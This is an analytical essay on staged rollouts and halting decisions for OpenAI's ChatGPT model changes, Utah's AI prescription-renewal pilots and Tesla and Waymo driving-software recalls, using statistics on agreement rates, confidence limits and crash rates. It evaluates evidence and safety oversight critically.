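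GPT-4o's known faults are a better reason for doubt. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman put the share of users with "unhealthy" relationships with ChatGPT at "way under" 1%, but even 0.1% of 700 million users is 700,000 people. The people who most wanted GPT-4o back probably included some of those it served worst, so their demand was weak evidence that it was good for them.

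On balance, restoring GPT-4o was sensible as a temporary measure, since OpenAI had given people no time to prepare. But if the aim was to protect people who depended on the model, OpenAI had little reason to exclude those who didn't pay. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had acted on feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who could also cancel their subscriptions.

### Why OpenAI withdrew the router from free users

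OpenAI kept the router after the first complaints about it, but on 11 December 2025 it removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Those users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI's release notes say the aim was to "maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a fuller account from Wired. An unnamed source told Wired that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Cost may also have mattered. In *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, Gizmodo suspects that the company expected many people not to notice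 the change.

If Wired's source is right, the increase in reasoning that Altman had presented as good news in August drove people away. Four months of data were better than one day's because the launch fault and the initial curiosity had passed. But the number of daily users is still a proxy. A person who waits two minutes for a correct answer may visit less often than one who gets a quick wrong answer and has to ask again. Under the old menu, fewer than 1% of free users chose a reasoning model on a given day, so returning to manual choice probably meant that most free users stopped using one.

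The withdrawal also raised a safety concern, since OpenAI had used the router to move conversations to reasoning models when users showed acute distress. Gizmodo and The Decoder treat this as a protection that free users lost. They probably lost less than that suggests, because OpenAI had already begun sending such conversations to the fast GPT-5 Instant in October, after finding in its own tests that Instant handled them as well as the reasoning model.

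### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate how many people cared about the model, because most users could not have chosen it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model menu.

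OpenAI didn't say what share of users had access to GPT-4o. If 5% did, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. If 2% did, the figure would be 5%.

Even users with access had to select GPT-4o themselves because it was no longer the default, and most people leave defaults alone. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This would have been most frustrating for people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support, and some may have stopped using it.

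A daily figure also misses occasional users. If everyone who still used GPT-4o did so on two days a week, 0.1% of users a day would mean 0.35% over the week. If 5% of users had access, that would be 7% of those with access.

The figure is still a fair measure of how many people would lose a model they were using on a typical day, and it partly reflects real satisfaction with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the complaints. But it doesn't measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if everyone had been able to. To find out, OpenAI could have offered both models with equal prominence to a random sample of all users, including free ones.

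A count of users also doesn't measure how much each person loses. People with a mild preference for GPT-4o had probably stopped using it by January, so those who remained were likely the most attached. If so, the number of users fell faster than the total harm that removing the model would cause.

### How attachment raises the cost of a rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by Wu's count. In a 12-week study that Wu cites, 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika generally formed relationships with it gradually, through continued conversation. Working habits presumably build up in the same way, as people learn which prompts suit a model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update after a few days, too soon for many people to have grown attached to that version. By August, removing GPT-4o meant breaking habits that were up to 15 months old.

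Users' attachment to a release increases C, the harm done by halting it if it is sound. This raises the halting threshold, C/(C + L), where L is the harm done by failing to halt a faulty release. If L is at first four times C, the threshold is 20%. If attachment then triples C and L stays the same, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 4), or 43%. Evidence that would have justified a rollback in the first week may no longer be enough a year later, which is a reason to look hardest for faults early on.

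The threshold doesn't rise like this if the attachment is itself the harm. A model that makes people unhealthily dependent does more damage the longer it runs, so L grows too. If both losses triple, the threshold is still 20%, but either mistake does three times as much harm.

An operator can make a rollout easier to reverse by leaving the old version available while people try the new one. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5 in the menu for three months. Advance notice also helps. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, but users got 15 days. Platformer had recommended several months, except where a model risked catastrophic harm. OpenAI later gave users of o3 90 days' notice and users of GPT-4.5 30 days, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

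More notice before GPT-4o's removal would have kept vulnerable people on a faulty model for longer. But Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who argued that losing a chatbot without warning may hurt someone who already relies on it for advice about their life. For such people, withdrawing the model gradually and helping them find other support would probably be safer than either cutting it off suddenly or keeping it indefinitely.

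## Utah's AI prescription pilots and the call to suspend them, 2026

In Utah's prescription pilots, the first patients have a physician who checks each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect. The state plans to remove this check in steps if the early results are good, so later patients would get a different service, whereas OpenAI's early and later users got much the same product. Utah therefore has to judge from supervised decisions how the AI would do without supervision.

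The main dispute is about Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited trial if the relevant regulator agrees. The office granted Doctronic a waiver in October 2025. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and the state refused.

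### How Doctronic's pilot works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal procedure. A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or old prescription label, which Doctronic checks against a national prescription database. The AI then asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If renewal seems appropriate, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If not, it escalates the case to a physician. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances.

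| Phase | What physicians do | How long it lasts under the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | Review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Review every decision after the AI has acted on it | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | Until the pilot ends |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally due to leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately, and the office must approve the move. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described a separate count for each class of medicine.

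### The board's demand and the state's refusal

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter of 20 April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Someone who keeps renewing a medicine without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, said at a March meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

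The state answered the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that the pilot was still in phase one. They considered the pilot already safe by the usual standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported to the state every month, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

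The state's reasoning is sound for phase one. If the reviewing physicians are careful, a bad recommendation only takes up some of their time and delays the patient, so suspending the pilot would have prevented little harm. It would also have stopped data collection. But the same reasoning doesn't hold for phases two and three, because it depends on a physician check that those phases remove. The board's clinical argument is strongest for those later phases.

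The state could pause the rollout by keeping the pilot in phase one instead of shutting it down. The American College of Physicians (2026) recommended something close to this in June, when it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they were safe. Staying in phase one would have addressed most of the board's concern about patients while letting the state keep learning from the pilot.

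The board's intervention had some effect even without a suspension. The state formed a joint working group with the board, and in May it proposed stricter rules for several drugs that board members had questioned.

### The first five months of data

In May the office published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

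Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither report gives the number of cases. If there were 250 cases, the AI recommended renewal in 180, and the 91% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Per 1,000 requests, the percentages convert to the following counts, assuming that a physician who called an escalation too cautious would have renewed the prescription.

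| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 65 cases in the top row matter most if physicians stop reviewing requests before the AI renews prescriptions. In these cases, about 6.5% of all requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first. In phase three, physicians would see only about three to six of those 65 renewals.

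The table also shows that physicians wanted more information in 258 cases, and that the AI would have gone ahead in 65 of them, or one in four. The 91% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because most requests are straightforward. A program that recommended renewal for everyone would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time.

This doesn't mean that 6.5% of patients would have come to harm, since a missing test result may turn out to be normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Although the company made these ratings itself, they are a reason to think that most of the 65 cases were not dangerous.

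The office accepted the needless escalations, writing that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is reasonable, since a needless escalation is far less serious than a harmful renewal. Escalated patients got a telehealth appointment with a person, according to the data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). But being too cautious with some patients doesn't make up for being too lax with others. The physicians judged the AI too cautious in 87 of every 1,000 cases and not cautious enough in 65.

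### Three ways to count agreement

A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. If only cases in which both objected count as errors, the AI's error rate falls from 6.5% of all requests to about 2.2% (3% of 72%).

This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it rechecked the renewals that the first physician had objected to but none that the first physician had approved. Suppose two equally strict physicians had independently reviewed every renewal the AI recommended, each objecting to 9%, with both objecting to the same 3%. Each would have been alone in objecting to another 6%, so at least one would have objected to 15%. The AI's agreement rate would then be 97% if a renewal needed approval from at least one physician, 91% if it needed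 approval from one chosen beforehand, and 85% if it needed approval from both.

In this example, the two physicians would agree with each other 88% of the time, close to the 91% agreement between the AI and the first physician. That fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. Some of the AI's apparent errors are therefore probably matters of opinion. But the agreement rates would look the same even if the physicians disagreed mostly about borderline cases while the AI made a few mistakes that neither of them would make.

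How agreement is counted matters because Utah's newer pilots must meet minimum agreement rates. Pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats a condition must reach at least 95%. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98% in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's result would miss the 95% threshold if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough. It would miss Legion's thresholds under either method.

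### What physicians' agreement leaves out

Agreement between the AI and a physician is a proxy for patient outcomes, and several features of phase one could inflate it. The reviewers know that the AI has already recommended the renewal, and the American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If reviewers missed three in ten of the problems they would have found on their own, the true share of requests with problems would be about 9.3% instead of 6.5%. Doctronic could measure this effect by secretly adding cases with known problems and counting how many the reviewers catch.

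Physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, or misunderstood the answer, the physician would see a clean record and wrongly agree with the AI that the renewal was appropriate. Finding such errors requires someone to interview a random sample of patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants to move to the next stage. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, a July Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should give better evidence than a few more months of the company's own reviews.

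Patient outcomes would be even better evidence, but phase one can't show what they would be with an unsupervised AI. According to the office's status report, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. But a physician had authorised every renewal in that time, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians. It would look the same if the AI had made dangerous recommendations and the physicians had stopped them all.

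The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals aren't reviewed very carefully either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve batches of refill requests with little review. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. And patients who can't renew in time may stop taking their medicine, which is also harmful. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

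An AI that renews prescriptions too readily 6.5% of the time might still be as safe as the average clinic. No one can tell from the pilot, because it has no control group. The state could get one by mixing Doctronic's cases with renewals from ordinary clinics and asking outside physicians to judge them without knowing which came from Doctronic.

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence is of little help in judging the safety of renewals. The company had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and found that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while the risk in a renewal often comes from changes since the last visit. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before allowing the pilot to start.

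### Patients who volunteer and drugs that change

The office acknowledges in its memo "an unknown self-selection bias in users". Patients choose to use Doctronic, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the early data look too good or too bad. People who are comfortable with an online health service may be younger and healthier than most patients. But the service also appeals to people without a regular doctor, who are less likely to have recent test results. By one estimate in the memo, about 22% of Utah's adults have no regular doctor. The mix of patients could also change as the service becomes better known.

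Some later users may not be honest. The office wrote in its status report that outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. It thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but people who want to trick the system into issuing a prescription have more reason to try once no physician is checking.

Doctronic's list of drugs has also changed during the pilot. Flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, are no longer on it. In May the office proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have recent laboratory results on file and see a physician after about 90 days. It proposed similar rules for long-term prednisone, a steroid, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

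These changes probably make the later phases safer than the early data suggest. They also weaken one of the office's arguments. In its memo, the office recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records but not require it, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, the office asks for laboratory results before some refills of listed drugs. In some of the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, they also wanted laboratory results that were missing.

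Other changes could make the AI less safe. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that it knows some escalations were needless. If it does, the AI may renew prescriptions in cases like some of the 193 it was right to escalate, as well as in cases like the 87 it escalated needlessly. The phase-one figures would then describe an older version of the AI, so the state should restart the count of reviewed cases after such a change.

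### What a fixed number of patients can show

By the rule of three, a gate of 250 patients with no serious events would still allow a true rate of up to 1.2%.

That assumes 250 separate patients, but the gate now counts prescriptions. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. If each patient had two prescriptions in the same group of medicines, 250 prescriptions would come from 125 patients, and the limit would be 2.4%.

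Counting each group of medicines separately is still an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug, and the pilot could have advanced without a single renewal of a blood thinner. But a group can include drugs with very different risks. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban. If the pilot counts renewals by those classes, uneventful aspirin renewals would count toward releasing apixaban from prior review.

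A minimum number of patients also doesn't ensure enough follow-up time. If Doctronic became popular, it could renew prescriptions for the 1,000 patients of phase two within a few weeks, before anyone had finished a 90-day supply. Harm from a dose that has become too high, or from an unnoticed condition, may take longer than that to appear. The state should require a minimum follow-up period as well as a minimum number of patients.

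Pass marks help, but chance affects them too. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time.

Nolla Health's acne pilot moves from one stage to the next after fewer cases than Doctronic's. Unlike Doctronic, Nolla's AI can issue a first prescription, which it bases on photographs of the patient's face and a set of medical questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

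If no serious event occurred among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit would be about 0.6%. These limits would be far too high for a blood thinner, but they are easier to accept for Nolla, whose AI may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. It may not treat severe acne or offer isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug taken by mouth.

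Nolla's system must also refuse certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or under 18. The state calls these rules hard stops, and a pilot of this kind can't advance if it has missed one. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether the system misses any. If five of the first 100 applicants should trigger one, and the system catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Instead of waiting for more of them to apply, engineers can run 300 invented cases through the system. If it catches every one, the limit for cases of that kind falls to 1%, but invented cases won't show how often real applicants give false answers.

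Serious harms from the riskier drugs Doctronic renews are harder to rule out. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without an event. Some patients on blood thinners will bleed even when a careful physician renews their prescriptions, so the state can't expect zero events. It would have to compare the bleeding rate with the rate among similar patients elsewhere.

If the independent evaluation confirms the agreement rate, phase one can therefore justify phase two for low-risk medicines, but not phase three. Phase two can provide evidence about outcomes that phase one can't, because the AI's decisions take effect without prior approval for the first time and physicians still review every one.

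### Moving back a phase

The state can reverse a phase if it goes badly. The office's FAQ describes an automatic halting rule for pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription beforehand. The office can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time, for any reason.

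This makes it less risky to advance on imperfect evidence, but only if someone notices the harm. Suppose that in phase three Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is a serious mistake. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it, so reviewers would take ten months on average to come across such a mistake, or 20 months with a 5% sample. Patients or pharmacists might report a problem sooner, but a patient who falls ill may not connect the illness with a renewal, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of.

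Reviewers could find serious mistakes faster by sampling unevenly. They could check every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals, which are also on the list, without doing more work overall.

### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, the most recent month for which its phase is public. Its first 12-month term ended in October, and any continuation would need a decision, according to the office's FAQ late that month. Nolla's pilot began in the autumn, and its term runs until 5 October 2027. It started in its first stage, in which a physician approves every prescription. The FAQ does not list a phase for Legion. August AI's pilot for prescription refills and Expect Fitness's pilot for pelvic-floor therapy had not begun by 8 October.

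## Driving software tested on selected drivers, cities and roads

Utah limits the harm from early mistakes by having physicians check the AI's work. Companies that release driving software have instead limited who uses it first or where it can drive. Tesla began with people who already drove carefully. Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, began with a few cities and kept its passengers off freeways. Both limits protect people, but they can exclude the conditions in which the software is most likely to fail.

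### Tesla's careful drivers, October 2021

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) was a driver-assistance system, so the driver remained responsible for the car. Popular Science reports that in October 2021 Tesla offered a new version to owners with high safety scores, which the cars calculate from how someone usually drives.

Tesla released this version, 10.3, late on Saturday 23 October. The next morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and cars braking for no reason, which could cause the car behind to hit them. Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the fault began when a car woke from a mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, 2021). The chips failed to communicate properly, the neural networks that interpret video ran irregularly, and the car sometimes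 calculated a negative speed for a nearby vehicle.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it restored an earlier version or switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports and no crashes.

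That is about one report for every 300 cars. A random group of 300 would have had a 63% chance of producing at least one report, and a group of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance. Tesla could probably have found the fault with a first stage less than a tenth of the size. The halt also left some drivers without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived.

Careful drivers were good testers for this fault because it depended on how the car woke up, not on who was driving. They reveal much less about what happens when the software makes a mistake and the driver isn't paying attention. If careful drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors and other drivers catch 90, the other drivers will crash ten times as often with the same software. An operator can partly correct for this by counting the errors drivers catch as well as crashes. It should also add some ordinary drivers before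 the full release, because careful ones may not use the software on difficult roads.

### School buses, autumn 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no drivers to select, so its early data depend on where and when its cars operate. By July 2025 they had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

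Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo also designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says these two aims came into conflict after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on because its software classified it as blocking the bus.

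The 100 million miles were little help here because Waymo's cars had driven them with earlier software. Cars testing the new release during the summer holidays would also have met few school buses. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a first stage with 5% of the fleet would have taken 12 weeks, on average, to produce one citation. Driving up to a parked school bus a few hundred times would have been a much quicker test.

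On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to issue a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo didn't halt its service in the meantime. Community Impact (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo on 20 November to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo kept driving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

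In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles whose software it had already corrected. In a software recall, a company formally admits a safety defect and commits to correcting it, and the cars can stay on the road.

The violations continued, reaching 24 in Austin by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). One had a different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

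Some earlier violations don't fit Waymo's explanation either. Atlanta's schools have counted nine since May 2025, three months before the August release, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo had probably found only one of several faults, as Anthropic had in August 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations that nobody sees don't lead to citations.

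### Flooded roads, spring 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that might flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, though it was still developing a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

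These restrictions did not prevent another failure a month later. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded parts of Atlanta. One empty car stalled in water that nearly reached its headlights, and another drove a newspaper reporter through several flooded streets before it stopped. The restrictions covered higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to these streets. WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) quotes an engineer who said that the cars, like people, have trouble judging how deep water is.

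Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and then, with more storms forecast, in Nashville and four Texas cities. By the following week it had resumed service in some of them. Waymo had little experience in some of these cities; service in Houston had begun only in February, according to Infobae's *Waymo suspendió el servicio de taxis autónomos en seis ciudades del sur* (2026).

In November Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service during a flood, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports. Five days later it paused the service before a storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). Halting service based on the forecast makes sense for cars that can't judge the depth of water, because it doesn't rely on the car to detect the danger. However, riders lose service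 unnecessarily when the forecast is wrong.

### Freeway construction zones, 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area on 12 November 2025. It had been operating them for over a year, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo to begin service on Phoenix freeways* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) reports that the first riders had volunteered to test new features. Unlike Tesla's testers, these volunteers weren't driving, so selecting them had little effect on the road situations the cars encountered.

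Waymo knew that freeways would bring new problems. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on them. Both later contributed to a halt. The details below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

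| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | Who acted | When freeway rides resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving | After Waymo improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again | From 25 June, with new software |
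| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a Bay Area construction zone, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic | California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere | Still suspended on 20 November |

The April measures improved the cars' response to closures, but in May some cars failed to recognise a construction zone and others entered one to avoid a different hazard. The June software was meant to correct both errors. The next incidents that California cited as grounds for its ban came 19 weeks after the restart.

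That quiet period was weaker evidence than it seemed. In the 27 weeks before the May halt, cars had entered construction zones on at least three separate days. If the rate had stayed at three days per 27 weeks, there would still have been about a 12% chance of 19 weeks without such a day. Waymo was probably driving more freeway miles by then, which makes the quiet period somewhat stronger evidence. The company could have tested the fix faster by setting out cones on a closed road.

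The incidents also came in clusters. Of the 16 entries in the table, 15 happened on three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Seven cars at one set of roadworks are therefore closer to one test than to seven. Clustering also means the operator can prevent further incidents by closing that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car makes a mistake.

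On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo had finished correcting the hand-signal fault but not the freeway fault.

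### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

None of these bus, flood and freeway incidents caused a reported injury, so an operator watching only injury crashes would have missed all three problems. Waymo has done very well on injury crashes. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the Bay Area.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and estimates human crash rates from police records. It adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes to include the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. The human figures exclude freeways.

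| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo analysed its own record, but it publishes its method and the crash reports it used. Differences in reporting probably don't explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo must report even minor contact, while people often don't report crashes to the police. A sober professional driver in a new car might be a fairer comparison, since the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Even so, the gap is so wide that Waymo is very probably safer than the average driver on the streets where it has driven most.

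Much of this safety has carried over to new cities. Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five areas, including 65% fewer in Los Angeles and 87% fewer in Atlanta, where it has driven only 8.6 million miles. There is less evidence about rarer crashes. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which its comparison lists as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A car no safer than a human driver would have had a 15% chance of having none.

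### How an average hides a rare condition

A crash rate is an average over many conditions, weighted by how often the cars meet each one. If cars meet condition i at a rate of fᵢ times per million miles, and crash in a share rᵢ of those meetings, the overall rate is

f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ + …

A move to another city can change every f while the software stays the same.

If Waymo's cars had met a flooded road once every 10 million miles, and someone had been injured each time, their rate of injury crashes would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate. In a wetter city, where the cars met a flooded road every 200,000 miles, the same fault would add five injury crashes per million miles, bringing the total to 5.67, or 50% above the human rate.

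About 89% of the miles in Waymo's comparison come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, which get much less rain than Atlanta. The evidence on flood safety depends on how many flooded roads the cars have encountered, and in the example, 100 million miles would include only ten. Even if the cars had handled all ten safely, their true failure rate on flooded roads could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

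An operator entering a new city should therefore list the conditions that are more common there and count how often its cars have encountered each one. Where the count is low, it can recreate the condition in tests or keep its cars away from it. Quartz (2026) reports a related caution from analysts that Waymo's safety record comes only from urban roads it has mapped in advance.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

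Deaths are so rare that even the overall death rate takes a very long time to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

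Driving 275 million miles once seemed out of reach for any company, but Waymo had driven about 271 million by the end of June 2026. Waymo says it now drives over four million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. At that pace, it could drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

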